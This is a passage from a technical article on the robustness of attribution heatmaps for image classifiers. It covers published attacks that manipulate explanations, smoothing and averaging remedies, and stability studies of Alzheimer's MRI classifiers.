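because $w_{ij}^+$ and $w_{ij}^-$ add up to $w_{ij}$. Kindermans and colleagues did not include this rule. The only LRP-like method that passed all their tests was PatternAttribution, which several of them had developed. It takes its reference point from the statistics of the data, which shift with the input.

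They also used the weakness to make a chosen picture appear in a heatmap. For a target map $\hat s$, they calculated the shift that makes gradient × input equal to $\hat s$ for one digit by dividing $\hat s$ by the gradient at each pixel and subtracting the original image. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. When the target was a drawing of a cat, a cat appeared in the maps from gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP. The method requires access to the network's biases, and a person looking at the shifted digit would notice the change.

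### Heatmaps made to order

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, achieved a similar result without altering the network. They searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert R(x') - R_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the network's output for all classes and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term pulls the heatmap towards a chosen target, and the second keeps the output the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. Another heatmap displayed a sentence stating that someone had manipulated the explanation.

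"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" (2019) tested whether small changes to a photograph could make its heatmap resemble a chosen target map. The tests on VGG-16 covered gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, LRP and three other methods, but not deconvolution, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each method. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals and every classification stayed the same, but the heatmaps closely resembled their targets. The attack also worked on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the developers of LRP, co-wrote the paper.

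This result shows that continuity does not guarantee a stable heatmap. Dombrowski and colleagues used LRP-α1β0 in the hidden layers and the pixel-range rule at the input layer, which is the kind of LRP that Montavon and colleagues found to be continuous. But a continuous map can still change steeply. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by an invisible 0.01 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 3.9. A map can change a lot over that distance and remain continuous, especially in a direction found by optimisation. Random noise rarely points in such a direction, so a method that passes a noise test may still be easy to manipulate.

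The paper's explanation for the gradient is geometric. All images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. In a ReLU network this surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, so a short step along the surface can keep the score constant and turn the gradient in a new direction. Replacing each ReLU with the softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_k(z) = \frac{1}{k} \log\big(1 + e^{kz}\big),$$

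rounds off the edges. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the normalised gradient is then at most $k\,C\,d$, where $d$ is the distance travelled along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. A smaller $k$ makes the function smoother and lowers the limit.

One suggested remedy is to calculate the heatmap with softplus units and a $k$ of around 1, while the original ReLU network continues to classify the images. This restored the original maps of the manipulated images for all six methods. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps worked less well. The proof does not cover LRP, though the experiments suggest that something similar applies. The smoothed map also explains a slightly different network from the one that made the decision.

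### Averaging over altered copies of an image

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, has nearly the same effect as softplus units. Suppose the noise in the three-pixel network changes only the third pixel, by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. At a brightness of 0.45, unit C is active in a quarter of the copies, so the average map is $(-0.5, 2.5, 2)$. At 0.5, it is active in half of them, and the average is $(-1, 3, 3)$. As the brightness rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the average map moves gradually from $(0, 2, 1)$ to $(-2, 4, 5)$. The map changes by a total of 8 while the brightness changes by 0.2, so the ratio is 40 instead of infinity.

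Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, gives exactly the softplus gradient if the noise is of a suitable kind. In deeper networks, they found only that the two maps look similar. SmoothGrad needs one backward pass for each copy, typically 10 to 50, while the softplus version needs one.

The same averaging works for LRP. Montavon and colleagues suggest shifting the image by a few pixels in different directions, computing a heatmap for each version, shifting the heatmaps back and averaging them. In the 2026 benchmark, averaging the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image roughly halved its sensitivity to noise on ResNet-50.

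The number of copies needed depends on how much the individual maps vary. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, show that the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies for both gradient and LRP maps, so quadrupling the copies halves the error. Their upper limit on the error grows with the sizes of the network's weights for gradient maps but does not depend on the weights for LRP-αβ.

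For a network with $n$ layers and a starting relevance of 1, each pixel's score under LRP-α1β0 stays within a range of width 1. For $\beta > 0$ the limit is

$$2^{\,n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1} .$$

With LRP-α2β1 and 16 layers, this comes to about 3.2 billion, so the limit is almost useless for that rule in practice. It is loose even for LRP-α1β0. By the same formula, 184 copies guarantee with 95% probability that a pixel's average score is within 0.1 of its true value, but the scores of all the pixels add up to only 1.

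For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers computed two separate averages of each method's scores and measured the distance between them. Without rescaling, the distance on ResNet-50 was hundreds of times larger for the squared gradient than for LRP-α1β0, but much of this gap may only reflect the different sizes of the scores. The table shows the results with Gaussian noise after the researchers scaled all the averages to the same length. A value above 1 means the LRP averages agreed better than the gradient averages.

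| Network | Copies in each average | Gradient distance ÷ LRP-α1β0 distance | Gradient distance ÷ LRP-α2β1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 25 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 50 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 100 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

LRP-α1β0 has a clear advantage and LRP-α2β1 a small one. But Binder and colleagues also use the independence from the weights to explain why LRP maps change so little when random numbers replace the trained weights. The same property may thus make the averages settle quickly and make LRP fail the randomisation test.

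Averaging heatmaps over noisy copies of an image removes random variation but not a systematic error. Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel values and found that SmoothGrad versions of LRP and gradient × input still changed, because every noisy copy had the same wrong reference point.

### Brain scans and repeated training

Medical researchers are particularly interested in stability because a doctor may act on a single patient's heatmap. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, compared LRP with guided backpropagation on a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. They used 969 scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy people from ADNI, a large public collection. The network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers. It correctly classified 87.96% of the 172 test scans, which came from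 30 patients and 30 healthy people who were not in the training data.

Three figures were calculated from the heatmap scores in each region of a brain atlas. The first is the sum of the scores, which depends strongly on the size of the region. The second, the density, is the sum divided by the number of voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels). The third, the gain, compares a person's score in the region with the average for healthy people.

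LRP assigned much of the relevance to the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The maps varied widely between patients, and those of healthy people showed very little relevance for the disease. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that LRP separated patients from healthy people better than guided backpropagation did.

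Part of that separation comes from the value each method starts with. LRP divides up the score for Alzheimer's disease, which is lower for healthy people. If a patient scores 0.9 and a healthy person 0.1, the patient's map has nine times as much relevance even if the two patterns are identical. Guided backpropagation usually starts from 1 for everyone. Böhle and colleagues relied mainly on LRP-α1β0 because it doesn't let healthy tissue reduce the relevance of a small damaged area nearby. But in ordinary classifiers, this rule gives almost the same pattern for every class. Computing the map for "healthy" on the same scans would show how much the patterns reflect the diagnosis.

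Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, also used ADNI scans, but trained the same network several times with identical settings. They compared gradient × input, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion, which covers part of the scan and records the change in the output. The review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) summarises the results. The distance between the average maps from different training runs was about ten times smaller for the three backward methods than for occlusion. LRP did best overall, and its ten highest-ranked brain regions were the most consistent between runs, whether ranked by sum, density or gain.

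The distances are hard to compare across methods because they depend on the size of the scores. The maps $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$ are ten times further apart than $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, although both pairs disagree completely. Agreement between regions avoids this problem, but large regions tend to have large total scores in every run, so density and gain are better evidence. The study also shares a laboratory and a data source with the work of Böhle and colleagues, and its result still needs to be replicated on other scans.

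Even a fair measure of agreement would not show which method is most faithful. Suppose two pixels always have the same value $x$ in the data. One network may compute its score as twice the first pixel and another as twice the second. They give the same output for every image, but their correct heatmaps are $(2x, 0)$ and $(0, 2x)$. A method that gave $(x, x)$ for both would be more stable but wrong about each network.

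Something similar may happen with brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, which affects many areas at once. *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (2019) describes a different kind of map for Alzheimer's classifiers, made by searching for the changes to a scan that stop the network from recognising the disease. The changes raise the values in patients' grey-matter maps, as if repairing the lost tissue. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) reports that five training runs of the same network in the 2019 study led to different maps, although the networks performed equally well. These maps come from the networks' responses to altered scans, so the networks may have relied on different areas. If they did, a heatmap method that produced the same heatmap for all five would have hidden the difference.

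A network can also rely on the wrong features in every run. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, examined classifiers for scans of 128 Alzheimer's patients and 290 healthy people. Maps from deep Taylor decomposition indicated that features outside the brain were crucial to the decisions. To address this, they calculated heatmaps during training and used them to steer the network towards relevant tissue. If the same outside features are available in every training run, the heatmaps can agree well between runs even though the classifier is unsuitable for diagnosis.
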